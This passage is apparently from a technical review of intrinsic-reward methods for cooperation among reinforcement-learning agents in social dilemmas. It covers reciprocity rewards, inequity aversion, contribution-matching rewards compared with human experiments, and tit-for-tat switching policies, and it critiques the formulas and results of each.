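Reciprocators clearly did better than selfish learners only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Coins result is not very informative, because each agent played only 16 games in a row and, according to Lee and colleagues, the Reciprocator's effect on its partner took about 25 games to appear in the original experiments.

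The low Stag Hunt score is more worrying. Each player gets 4 points if both hunt the stag. If only one does, that player gets nothing and the one hunting hare gets 3. A selfish player therefore does best to hunt the stag when its partner does. But by the printed formula, with a weight of 5, the reciprocal reward makes hunting hare the better choice in that round for a Reciprocator whose balance is below −0.05. This may be part of the reason for the low score, which Lee and colleagues do not explain.

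### Is it still the same dilemma?

Giving both players an added reward changes the game they are playing. If the reciprocal reward is large enough, cooperating may become the best move, in which case the agents have not solved the original dilemma. Zhou and colleagues raise this concern and answer it in an earlier version of their paper by plotting both kinds of reward for an example run of two Reciprocators in Coins. The reciprocal reward quickly fell to a negligible fraction of the total.

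This is a weak answer, because a reward can affect behaviour even if the agent never receives it. Suppose a Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a balance of 0.2 and cooperates 99% of the time. Because it usually cooperates, cooperating has an influence of only 0.02 and earns it 5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.02 points. Defecting would have an influence of −1.98 and lose it 1.98 points, almost twice the 1 point it would gain from the game. The rewards it receives look negligible, but the penalty for defecting still determines what it does. The rewards would also look negligible if both players had settled into defecting, since predictable behaviour has almost no measured influence.

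The reciprocity reward changes the game without making it fully cooperative. Two Reciprocators have opposite balances, so at any moment the reward can favour kindness by only one of them, and it favours harm by the other. It adds nothing to the first move of a game that starts with a zero balance. If both players always defect, their balances stay at zero and neither earns anything extra for changing. Cooperation still has to emerge from each player learning that the other repays what it does. Pairing a Reciprocator with a partner that lacks the reward is a cleaner test, because that partner is still playing the original game.

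### Weights, code and longer games

Zhou and colleagues set the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand, at 5.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.0 in Coins. They acknowledge that a fixed weight may poorly balance influencing the partner against earning points now, and they suggest adjusting it during training.

The right weight for the reciprocal reward also depends on the size of the payoffs. The reciprocal reward multiplies two influences, so doubling every payoff doubles the environment reward but quadruples the reciprocal reward. To keep the same balance, the designer would have to halve the weight. Lee and colleagues kept the weight at 5.0 in all their two-move games, although their payoffs spanned 4 or 5 points, compared with only 3 for Zhou and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' Reciprocators may therefore have given the reciprocal reward too much weight.

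Before their tournaments, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the Reciprocator's influence on its partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The published formula failed with all eight random seeds, while the released code succeeded with all eight. They do not say how the two differ. The code is therefore the safer starting point for rebuilding the agent, and the worked examples above may not describe exactly what the successful agents learned from.

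All of Zhou and colleagues' experiments had two players, and their sampled games lasted 32 steps, although longer tests were already possible. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) had demonstrated another shaping method in games with long time horizons and reported a fundamental problem with Coins as a test. Lee and colleagues' matches were even shorter than Zhou and colleagues' games, at 16 to 20 steps. No published study seems to have tested Reciprocators in Cleanup or Harvest.

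Those games would be hard for an agent whose balance of help and harm never decays, because small errors would add up. If the agent overestimated the harm it received by just 0.01 points per step, its balance would be off by about 0.3 after 32 steps but by 10 after 1,000. With a weight of 1, it would then earn 10 points for every point of harm it did to an innocent partner. A decay factor like the one in Eccles and colleagues' niceness score would limit the error, but it would also shrink the part of the balance that reflects real help and harm. The agents' limited view in Cleanup and Harvest is another obstacle.

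## Penalties for earning more or less than others

An inequity-averse agent loses reward when it earns more or less than the others. Unlike Imitators and Reciprocators, which judge what a partner does, it considers only what everyone earns, so it can respond to free-riders without knowing what free-riding looks like in a particular game. But this works as reciprocity only when differences in earnings come from differences in behavior.

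### Fehr and Schmidt's utility

The penalty comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, who wanted a single explanation for several puzzling findings about people. For example, people take opportunities to free-ride when cooperation is voluntary, but cooperation becomes stable once they can punish free-riders, even though punishing costs the punisher. Fehr and Schmidt showed that such findings make sense if some people care about equity. In a group of N players, player i's utility is

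Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own payoff and the sums run over the other players. As in the two-player version, α weights envy and β weights guilt. The two penalties do not cancel. If a player earns 10 while two others earn 14 and two earn 6, it loses 2α + 2β, even though its payoff equals the group's average.

Fehr and Schmidt expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found average weights of 0.467 for being behind and 0.331 for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results from learning agents with weights of α = 5 for being behind and β = 0.05 for being ahead. The first is far higher than the human average and the second is lower, but the scales differ because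 the agents compare running totals instead of single payoffs.

### Comparing running totals

In Cleanup or Harvest, two agents may eat equally often but at different moments. A comparison of their rewards at each step would find one agent ahead and then the other, although neither is doing better overall. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each agent j a smoothed total of its recent rewards, called a *trace*:

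eⱼ(now) = γλ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a number that the designer chooses. The agent's training reward is its environment reward minus the two penalties, with traces in place of payoffs:

training reward = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The 2018 paper misprints the last term, the guilt penalty, by subtracting agent j's trace from itself. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct version, shown above.

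Because an apple stays in the trace for many steps, the agent is penalized for it many times. Demir and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so an apple's weight halves about every 6 steps and adds up to about 9.2 over time. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 9.2β for each apple it eats. At β = 0.05 the loss is 0.46 points and the apple is still worth eating, but it no longer is when β is above about 0.11. If the trace faded more slowly, with γλ = 0.97, the agent would lose 1.67 points per apple even at β = 0.05, so a designer has to choose β and λ together.

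Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe everyone's trace at every step, although each agent sees only a small window of the map.

### Two routes to cooperation

Guilt directly penalizes the free-rider. An agent that eats apples while others clean the river earns more than they do, so it immediately starts to lose reward.

Envy gives an agent that holds back a reason to use the fining beam, because it falls behind agents that do not hold back and can close the gap by fining them. With Demir and colleagues' decay, the effect of a 50-point fine on the target's trace takes about 34 steps to shrink below 1 point, so a single hit removes the target's lead for some time. The target can learn from this even if it is not inequity-averse, because the fine lowers its environment reward.

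Both routes could also help with the delay between overeating and the shortage that follows. An inequity penalty, or a fine from an envious agent, reaches an agent while it is still overeating. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system".

### What five agents did

Hughes and colleagues tested the guilt and envy penalties separately in groups of five agents, with selfish A3C agents for comparison. The two penalties worked in different games.

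| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large gain in collective return | Small gain when all five agents had it |
| Envy | No gain | Large gain, even with one envious agent in five, but heavy losses to fines |

**Guilt in Cleanup.** In the successful groups, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, whereas Eccles and colleagues' imitators all took turns cleaning and eating. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the fastest way for an agent that is ahead to reduce its guilt penalty, since it makes more apples for others. This explains why an agent would start cleaning. It explains less clearly why the same two kept cleaning, because an agent that has fallen behind no longer has a guilt penalty to reduce.

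Guilt worked in Cleanup only when guilty agents made up a large proportion of the group. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because a guilty agent that cleans has no reason to retaliate when selfish learners eat the resulting apples. Envy did not help in Cleanup because fining free-riders makes free-riding less rewarding without making cleaning more rewarding.

**Envy in Harvest.** A single envious agent was enough to make the other four, all selfish learners, harvest sustainably. Fines suit this game because cooperating means holding back, and an agent can be fined the moment it takes too much. Guilt is a noisier signal here because who is ahead depends on where the apples are, and this changes quickly.

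The groups ate many more apples than selfish groups, but they lost much of the gain to penalties from policing. Each hit takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, so the group breaks even only if the hit saves 51 apples.

Mohamed and colleagues later rebuilt these agents with PPO and different maps. In Cleanup, five inequity-averse agents collected 964 apples per game, compared with 248 for five selfish agents. In Harvest, all seven agents had the penalty, and their average collective return was −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. Only fines can make the total negative, so there must have been at least 38 hits per game on average. The 95% interval was ±4,576, so the outcome varied widely between runs. In some runs the agents fired at one another, and in others they almost stopped harvesting. This suggests that a group in which everyone polices can do far worse than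 a selfish one, which is compatible with the result for one envious agent.

The gain in Cleanup also depended on group size. Inequity-averse groups collected 820 apples with three agents but only 345 with seven, hardly more than the 313 collected by seven selfish agents. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that agents in larger groups have more co-players to fall behind. That cannot explain the decline in Cleanup, because the agents they selected for groups of three and seven had α = 0, so they were not penalized for earning less than others.

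They also had to settle for a weak penalty, because agents with strong guilt (a large β) harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. They attribute this to the way traces undervalue the position of an agent that is cleaning.

One remedy is to add an estimate of each agent's future rewards to its trace, so that a cleaner gets credit for the apples it can expect. In agents that estimated one another's rewards instead of observing them, this doubled the Cleanup harvest, to 1,353 apples. But it worked only when agents saw the whole map. When they saw a 15 × 15 window, as in the original games, agents that observed one another's true rewards collected 573 apples without the added estimate and none with it. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the failure to bad estimates, since the network had to estimate another agent's future rewards from a part of the map it had not learned to value.

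### Delaying the penalty

To test the early-warning explanation, Hughes and colleagues delayed the intrinsic reward. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

The penalty must therefore arrive soon after the behaviour that causes it. This fits the explanation but is not specific to inequity aversion. Delaying any useful intrinsic reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which action caused it, so an imitator with a delayed matching penalty would probably do worse too. The test does rule out the possibility that the penalty helps only by making apples less rewarding in general, since a delayed penalty would also do that.

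### Why guilt and envy suit different games

Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on the short-term payoffs of a large group. Suppose that a cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d greater than c, and that x of the N agents cooperate. The average payoff is

average = d − (d − c) × x/N

Guilt leaves the cooperators' payoff at c, since they are never ahead. A defector's payoff falls in proportion to its lead over the average:

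defector's payoff with guilt = d − β(d − c) × x/N

(Their appendix swaps the two symbols and writes α for guilt. The formulas here keep the usual meaning.)

Cooperating is better when x/N is greater than 1/β. With β = 2, more than half the group must already be cooperating, and with β = 1.25, more than 80%. Guilt makes cooperating better only when most of the group cooperates, because a defector surrounded by other defectors is not ahead of anyone and so has no guilt penalty.

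Under these formulas, β must exceed 1, because the harm to others comes later and the lead is therefore no larger than the gain. In the earlier two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, β only had to exceed 1/4, because defecting also took points from the partner and so created a lead four times as large as the gain. The weight of 0.05 used in the experiments is closer to the threshold of 1 than it looks, because the trace multiplies it.

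With envy, both payoffs fall by an amount that depends on how far the average is above a cooperator's payoff:

cooperator's payoff with envy = c − k_C × (average − c)

defector's payoff with envy = d − k_D × (average − c)

The constant k_C measures how much a cooperator loses through envy, and k_D measures how much a defector loses through fines. If k_D is larger than k_C, cooperating is better when

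(k_D − k_C) × (1 − x/N) > 1

This condition is easiest to satisfy when few agents cooperate, because cooperators then have the most reason to fine defectors. If k_D − k_C is 2, cooperating is better than defecting until half the group cooperates. Beyond that, the fines are too weak to deter the remaining defectors, so the group settles at a mix of cooperators and defectors.

Guilt therefore needs a group that already contains several cooperators, while envy needs one with many defectors. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents start by learning to cooperate in Cleanup and to defect in Harvest, which would explain the results. This seems plausible, because nobody in Cleanup eats until somebody has cleaned, whereas an agent in Harvest earns its first rewards by taking whatever apples it can find.

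The argument for envy depends on fines hurting defectors more than cooperators, but the formula for envy does not guarantee this, because an envious agent gains by fining whoever is ahead. Hughes and colleagues offer two reasons why defectors might still be the main targets: the behaviour that keeps an agent out of the policing agent's way may itself be cooperative, and policing agents may avoid fining one another because of the risk of retaliation. The second reason cannot apply with only one envious agent, and Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest groups show that it does not always hold with seven.

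### Adding concern for others

An agent can make rewards more equal without contributing anything, for example by leaving some apples for others. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a conference paper posted in July 2026, therefore combine fairness with altruism. For two agents, their utility is

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

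"Own" and "other's" are the returns each agent will earn from then on, so this agent considers future rewards, whereas an inequity-averse agent considers past ones. The weight a measures selfishness. When ρ is 1, u is an ordinary weighted average, so the agent ignores inequality. (The paper says this happens when ρ is 0, but that doesn't match its formula.) Lowering ρ reduces the utility of unequal returns. With the paper's settings for Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the agent's utility is 100 if both agents earn 100, but about 0.5 if it earns 200 and its partner earns nothing.

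In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents in pairs trained using the reciprocity reward learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse pairs. They also earned about 310 points per game, compared with 140. In the normal version, both agents learned to clean in 6 runs, compared with 3 for inequity-averse pairs.

When Wei and colleagues varied ρ alone, a stronger preference for fairness made both rewards and cleaning more equal but did not significantly change total cleaning. Total cleaning rose when they made the agents less selfish. In their inequity-averse pairs, the free-rider reduced the inequality mostly by leaving apples for its partner, and the pair did not clean more. Leaving apples may reduce inequality more easily in a pair than in a group of five, but the result still weakens Hughes and colleagues' claim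 that guilt naturally leads to cleaning.

### When unequal rewards reflect unequal cooperation

In a symmetric game, where all agents have the same abilities and opportunities, an agent that keeps earning more than the others is probably taking more or contributing less. Penalising the gap then has much the same effect as penalising a difference in cooperativeness. The essay *Why social preferences matter* nevertheless treats reciprocity and inequity aversion as separate preferences, because reciprocity is a response to friendly or hostile actions.

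Hughes and colleagues built three small games that show the difference. In these games, two agents collect apples in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

- In *Dictate apples*, the left agent has all the apples and can send those it has not eaten to the right agent.
- In *Give apples*, the left agent has twice as many apples as the right agent and can create more for it at no cost to itself.
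- In *Take apples*, the left agent again has twice as many, and the right agent can destroy those that the left agent has not eaten.

Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of these games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Dictate and Give, even though pressing it in Dictate could only reduce their own harvest. Envious agents pressed it in Take.

The guilty agents were generous to their partner and the envious agents hurt theirs, but neither response was reciprocal, because the inequality came from where the apples were placed and not from anything the partner had done. Some people respond to inequality in similar ways in experiments, and Hughes and colleagues wanted to model that behavior.

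An unequal start can also make people less likely to share with someone who trusts them. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) studied a game in which one player chooses whether to trust another, who then chooses whether to share. When Stringhi doubled the first player's starting allocation, the frequency of sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3%, and the frequency of trusting fell from 34.4% to 14.1%. Stringhi attributes an important part of the effect to the second player's aversion to having less than the first.

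### The prisoner with five extra years

Demir and colleagues show that the penalty can fail badly when players' roles differ. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs are negative years in prison. The column prisoner has an earlier conviction and so serves five extra years regardless of what either prisoner does.

| | Column prisoner cooperates | Column prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
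| Row prisoner cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Row prisoner defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner still saves a year by defecting, and both still do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But the column prisoner always gets the longer sentence. Even when it defects and the row prisoner cooperates, it gets 5 years and the row prisoner gets 3, so comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the one treated unfairly.

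Envy makes this worse. Defecting reduces the column prisoner's gap behind the row prisoner from 5 years to 2 if the row prisoner cooperates, and from 8 years to 5 if the row prisoner defects. Because the gap shrinks by 3 years either way, envy adds 3α to the advantage of defecting, even against a partner that always cooperates.

Guilt has the opposite effect on the row prisoner, who is always ahead. Cooperating shortens the gap by 3 years whatever the column prisoner does. If β is above 1/3, the row prisoner does better by cooperating even when the column prisoner defects.

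Neither prisoner's bonus for cooperating depends on what the other does, so the penalty is no longer reciprocal. It makes one prisoner cooperate unconditionally and gives the other an extra reason to exploit the first.

### Corrections for unequal roles

Demir and colleagues make three changes to the penalty.

**Normalisation.** They compare each agent with its own range of outcomes before comparing it with anyone else:

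normalised trace = (trace − lowest trace so far) / (highest trace so far − lowest trace so far)

In the example, the row prisoner's payoffs range from −3 to 0 and the column prisoner's from −8 to −5. On a scale from 0 to 1, both prisoners now get 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection, 1 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The gap is zero when both act alike, and a lone defector is ahead by 1. Cooperating rather than defecting therefore gains β if the other prisoner cooperates and loses α if the other defects, so the penalty is reciprocal again. Since defecting still saves a year, β must exceed 1 for cooperation to be worthwhile.

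Normalisation corrects for lasting differences between roles, but not for luck. An agent that happens to find a rich patch of apples still moves towards the top of its own range. That range also reflects what the agent has achieved so far, not what it could achieve. If others have always kept an agent poor, a slightly less bad spell will move it towards the top of its range, as if it were doing well.

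The designer multiplies each agent's α and β by that agent's own factor φ, and so can hold some agents to a higher standard than others. Demir and colleagues compare this to progressive taxation and say that φ should be larger for agents with inherent advantages or more influence on others. These two criteria conflict in one version of Coins, where a "high-reward" agent earns 1.5 points per coin and a "low-reward" agent earns 0.5. The low-reward agent does more harm when it steals, because its partner loses 3 points instead of 1, but its φ was 4 and the high-reward agent's was 12. The designer has to choose these factors in advance, although Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them.

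With local feedback, an agent receives the current normalised traces of only the agents it can see. For each agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent it can see, so information spreads through the group as agents meet. This requires less information than the original method, in which agents observe everyone's trace at all times, but agents still have to report honestly how well they are doing.

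### Results with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues tested the corrected penalty in unequal versions of Coins and Harvest, using agents that learn Q values with a deep network. They also applied the three changes to *social value orientation*, a method from *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020). This method expresses the ratio of others' average reward to the agent's own as an angle and penalises the agent for departing from a target angle. A target of 45° favours equal rewards.

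In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took every coin they could and averaged zero reward. The original inequity penalty produced some cooperation, but the high-reward agent in particular kept taking the other agent's coins. With the corrected penalty, both agents learned faster to collect only their own coins.

Harvest had ten agents, five of which earned three times as much per apple as the other five. The beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under the original inequity penalty, with α = 3, the low-reward agents stopped moving, leaving the apples to the high-reward agents. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty the low-reward agents incurred for earning less than others. Under the original social value orientation, the low-reward agents kept playing but fired mainly at high-reward agents, which reduced the gap in rewards without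 making the harvest more sustainable. The corrected versions of both methods gave more balanced results. Both kinds of agent harvested, and there was no sign of one kind targeting the other.

The corrections also helped when agents had different abilities. In one version of Harvest, five agents had a wider beam than the rest. The original inequity penalty increased the difference in behaviour between the two kinds of agent, while the corrected penalty removed that difference and led to less firing.

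These results come from ten runs per method, but Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only together. Of these, normalisation removes the incentive to defect in the prisoner example, so it may account for much of the improvement. The larger weights may also have contributed, since the original agents had the same basic α and β without the extra factors of 4 to 13.5. But normalised traces need larger weights to have the same effect, so a large φ does not necessarily mean that the corrected agents had a stronger penalty. Separating the effects of normalisation and larger weights would require a test with normalisation and one common φ for all agents.

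## Keeping to the group's average contribution

An inequity penalty compares what agents earn. *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021, revised 2023) uses nearly the same formula to compare how much agents contribute. The agents play Cleanup and lose reward for cleaning less of the river than the group average, and a little for cleaning more. McKee and colleagues interpret this as a motive to have a good reputation, and they compared groups of these agents with groups of people.

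### The reward

At each step, an agent's intrinsic reward is

intrinsic reward = −α × max(group average − own contribution, 0) − β × max(own contribution − group average, 0)

Each agent has its own fixed weights, with α drawn at random between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20. At the midpoints, 2.7 and 0.18, an agent ten units below the average loses 27 points, 15 times the 1.8 points lost by an agent ten units above it.

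An agent's contribution is a running total that gains 1 on each step the agent cleans and shrinks by 3% per step, so without cleaning it halves in about 23 steps. If the agent cleaned at every step, the total would approach 33. Eccles and colleagues' hand-written score for Cleanup is the same kind of total, but it decays faster.

Unlike an inequity penalty, this reward does not treat an agent as badly off when it is busy cleaning or has been unlucky in finding apples. But the designer has to decide in advance what counts as contributing, and every agent has to know that definition. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which restates the same model and data, lists this as a limitation.

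### Matching or a push to contribute

The reward meets the earlier test for reciprocity. An extra unit of cleaning raises an agent's reward by 2.7 points if it is below the average and lowers it by 0.18 if it is above, so cleaning is worth more in a group that cleans more. But an agent surrounded by free-riders has only a weak reason to stop cleaning, whereas Eccles and colleagues' imitators are penalized equally for being too kind or too unkind.

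The difference between the weights matters most when an agent cannot predict the average. Suppose the average is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If both weights were equal, the agent would minimise its expected penalty by contributing 5. With weights of 2.7 and 0.18, it should contribute about 9.4. In general, the best contribution is one that the average stays below with probability

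(α − k) / (α + β)

where k is what a unit of contribution costs the agent in lost apples. With k = 0, this is 94%. As long as k is below 1.26, agents do best to aim above the middle of the range they expect. If they all do so, the average rises.

This upward push depends on contributions being unpredictable. Once everyone contributes the same steady amount, the penalty is zero, whatever that amount is. An agent then loses 2.7 points for each unit it contributes below that amount and 0.18 for each unit above it. The formula can therefore keep a group at a low level as well as a high one, and the level it settles at depends partly on what happened while its members were still exploring.

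The Cleanup game itself makes the lowest level of contribution less stable, because a lone cleaner also gets to eat apples. In the human games, participants who were the only substantial cleaner in their group collected an average of 150 apples, compared with 110 per person in groups with none.

The trained agents contributed close to the maximum possible. About 500 units of waste appear in a 1,000-step game, and groups whose members could see everyone's contributions cleaned on 422 steps. This looks more like the result of a push to contribute than of matching alone.

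It is unclear how strong the intrinsic reward was. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues report that by the end of training it was always small compared with the environment reward, and they see it as a nudge that helps agents discover cleaning. The printed formula implies a much larger penalty. Even if five agents spaced those 422 cleaning steps evenly and took them in rotation, each would lose about 360 points per game to the penalty and earn only about 121 from the environment. The code presumably scales the penalty in a way that neither paper mentions. A penalty that agents have learned to avoid can still determine what they do, as with the Reciprocators.

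### Agents and people in the same game

McKee and colleagues trained two populations of 120 agents each, one with identifiable contributions and one with anonymous contributions. They drew the five players in each training game at random from one population, so no agent had a regular partner. After training, they stopped the learning, divided each population into 24 groups of five and had every group play seven games.

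The 120 human participants also formed 24 groups of five, but the same people played in both conditions, with seven games in each. Half the groups started with the identifiable condition. Participants received £15 plus half a penny per point. Their games lasted 2,000 steps, or about two minutes, and had different rates of pollution and apple growth from the agents' games, so the scores are not directly comparable.

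The supplement describes what players could observe:

| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People | Each player has a different colour, and five bars show everyone's recent cleaning | The other players all look alike, and one bar shows only the participant's own cleaning |
| Agents | Contribution information for all five agents | Contribution information about others only when they are within nine cells |

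Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe the agents' anonymous condition differently, as contribution information corrupted by substantial noise. Noise and limited range could have different effects. With limited range, an agent in the orchard may not see the cleaning at the river, so it compares itself with too low an average and gets too small a penalty.

The agents' intrinsic reward is calculated from this same information, so anonymity changed the reward itself. It is not surprising that they cleaned less when less of this information was available. Where and when they cleaned is a better test of the model, because the reward formula has no term for location or timing.

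*Territoriality* measures how little the group members' areas of the river overlap, from 0 (identical areas) to 1 (entirely separate areas). *Turn-taking* measures how many other visits to the river come between two visits by the same player. It is 0 if one player makes every visit and 1 if all five rotate.

| Average per game | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | F(1, 311) | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | F(1, 310) |
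|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning, whole group | 422 | 299 | 1,090.7 | 396 | 337 | 199.4 |
| Collective return | 604 | 339 | 2,030.3 | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.58 | 432.0 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 138.4 |
| Turn-taking | 0.75 | 0.56 | 758.3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 |

The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, and all eight differences have p < 0.0001. These tests treat each game as a separate observation. But all the agents' games in a condition come from one population that learned together, so the large F values are weak evidence that a second training run would give the same result.

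All four measures moved in the same direction for agents and people, but the effects on people were much smaller. Identifiability raised the agents' collective return by 78% and the people's by 25%.

The evidence for human turn-taking is especially weak. Five players who visited the river equally often but in random order would have a turn-taking score of about 0.59. The human groups scored 0.62 and 0.58, so neither condition produced much rotation. The agents' score of 0.75 is clearly above the random level. In a mediation analysis, turn-taking accounted for 47% of identifiability's effect on collective return among agents and 29% among people, but this analysis is correlational and cannot establish that turn-taking caused the gain.

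The reward gives agents a reason to take turns cleaning. An agent returning from the river has a high contribution total, which raises the average and leaves the others below it. They now lose reward until they clean too, while the first agent can eat apples until its total fades. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents also rotate because it is easy to learn to go next when a cleaner leaves the river, a reliable sign that apples will soon become scarce. This explanation could also apply to people. Agents exploring at random would rarely keep to separate territories long enough to learn that doing so works.

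### What the human data support

The experiment supports the claim that people clean more when contributions are visible and players are recognisable, but it does not establish that people have anything like this intrinsic reward. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues say they do not claim that reputation underlies human cooperation in the game, and that other models might fit the same facts.

Participants reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 7, compared with 1.82 in the anonymous condition. But they could also fine one another, in which case the person imposing the fine lost 4 points and the target lost 40. The colours and bars made it easier to find the right person to fine, so some participants may have cleaned to avoid punishment. Because the colours and bars appeared together, it is also impossible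 to separate the effect of being recognised from the effect of knowing what others contribute.

The human groups did not improve significantly between their first and last games in either condition, whereas each agent learned from 100 million steps of experience. Whatever made people clean more when they were identifiable seems to have been present from the first game, so the model may predict the outcome without describing how people reach it.

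Simpler public goods experiments also give little support to a strong matching motive. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), who also found widespread confusion about the payoffs, showed some participants only their own earnings and others only their groupmates' contributions. Experiments usually show both. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among participants who saw only their earnings. Information about groupmates had little or no effect on the decline.

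People also differ more from one another than these agents do, whose weights all fall within narrow ranges. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) inferred rewards from the decisions of 2,938 participants instead of assuming them. They classified 21.4% as "Switchers", who often alternated between cooperative and selfish intentions. In a meta-analysis they cite, 61.3% of people contributed according to what others did and 19.2% contributed nothing, or about one person per group of five.

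### Answering an average instead of a partner

A free-rider affects an agent less when the agent matches the group's average than when it matches a single partner. Suppose four agents each have a contribution of 10 and the fifth has none. The average is 8, so each of the four is 2 units above it and loses only 0.36 points per step. They have little reason to clean less, and doing so would hurt one another as well as the free-rider. The free-rider loses 21.6 points per step if it has the same reward, but nothing if it is a selfish learner.

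Raising β would make the four respond more strongly, but one persistent free-rider could then drive down everyone else's contributions. If the four reduced their contributions to 8, the new average would be 6.4. If they kept matching the average, their contributions would fall by a fifth with each adjustment, reaching about a tenth of the original level after ten. A small β prevents this collapse by making agents tolerate free-riding, but that also removes most of the deterrent. Eccles and colleagues' groups avoid the problem because all four imitators follow one innovator.

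In simulations where agents tend to copy what is common around them, this conformity can either increase or reduce cooperation. Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026), in *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, simulated 1,000 agents that imitated neighbours partly because of their payoffs and partly because those neighbours followed the local majority. When every agent had the same number of neighbours, conformity strengthened existing trends and helped cooperation overall. When a few agents had many more connections than the rest, conformity reduced cooperation, because those agents became vulnerable to the behaviour of less connected neighbours. They report that in an earlier simulation, *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (2016), conformity sped up convergence to full cooperation or full defection, and payoffs stopped mattering when nearly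 everyone conformed. These agents copy strategies instead of learning by reinforcement, and their conformity lacks the contribution reward's strong upward bias.

People may contribute more when others do because they are reciprocating kindness or because they are conforming to what others do. Bardsley and Sausgruber (2005), in *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision*, designed an experiment to separate the two motives and attributed about a third of this tendency to conformity. Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, attributed only a tenth to conformity, a quarter to inequality aversion and about two thirds to residual factors such as confusion, and found that reciprocity played little role. The contribution reward does not distinguish these motives, since it depends only on how much everyone cleans.

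McKee and colleagues' method is close to the conformity variant that Eccles and colleagues proposed, because it has no innovator and each agent's target depends on everyone's behavior. The main difference is the lopsided penalty, which pushes the group in one direction, as mutual matching alone would not. McKee and colleagues also use a hand-written count of cleaning, so their results do not show whether agents could learn what to match, as the niceness network does.

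Anonymity weakened the contribution reward by hiding contributions, even though that reward uses only the agent's own total and the average, not identities. Hiding the innovator's conduct should weaken an imitator's reward in the same way, and an imitator also has to know which player is the innovator. Anonymity should therefore affect the original imitators too, although Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that it would not, because these imitators respond to how nice others are and not to who they are.

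Eccles and colleagues expected that conforming agents might cooperate better with people. McKee and colleagues did not test this, because every group in their experiments was either all agents or all people.

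## Reciprocity without a matching reward

Agents can reciprocate without a reciprocity reward. A designer can write the rule for responding to a partner by hand and train only the policies that the rule chooses between. Alternatively, the designer can vary the agents' rewards during training so that agents get more reward if they notice how a partner behaves. By comparison, a reciprocity reward lets an agent learn how to respond, so the designer needs to know less about the game, but the learned responses tend to be less distinct.

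### Switching between two policies

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of tit-for-tat for longer games. Before it meets its partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy from the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish policy from its own reward alone. It starts each game with the cooperative policy and keeps a tally of what its partner gains by not cooperating:

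gain = Q(s, partner's action) − Q(s, cooperative action)

Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from the next step on. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for k steps, then clears the tally and cooperates again. It chooses k so that the punishment lowers the partner's return by more than α times the tally, where α is greater than 1.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, a partner gains 1 point by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 for each round of mutual defection that follows, so one round of punishment is enough if α is below 2. In Coins, a player in a cooperative pair earns about 0.13 more points per step than one in a selfish pair, so the agent has to play selfishly for about 8 steps to outweigh the partner's gain from stealing one coin.

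To estimate the partner's gain, the agent simulates the game many times from the current state. The partner starts with the action it took in half of the simulations and with the cooperative action in the other half. The gain is the difference in the partner's average score between the two halves. A partner that takes an unusual route to its own coin gains nothing by it, so the agent keeps cooperating.

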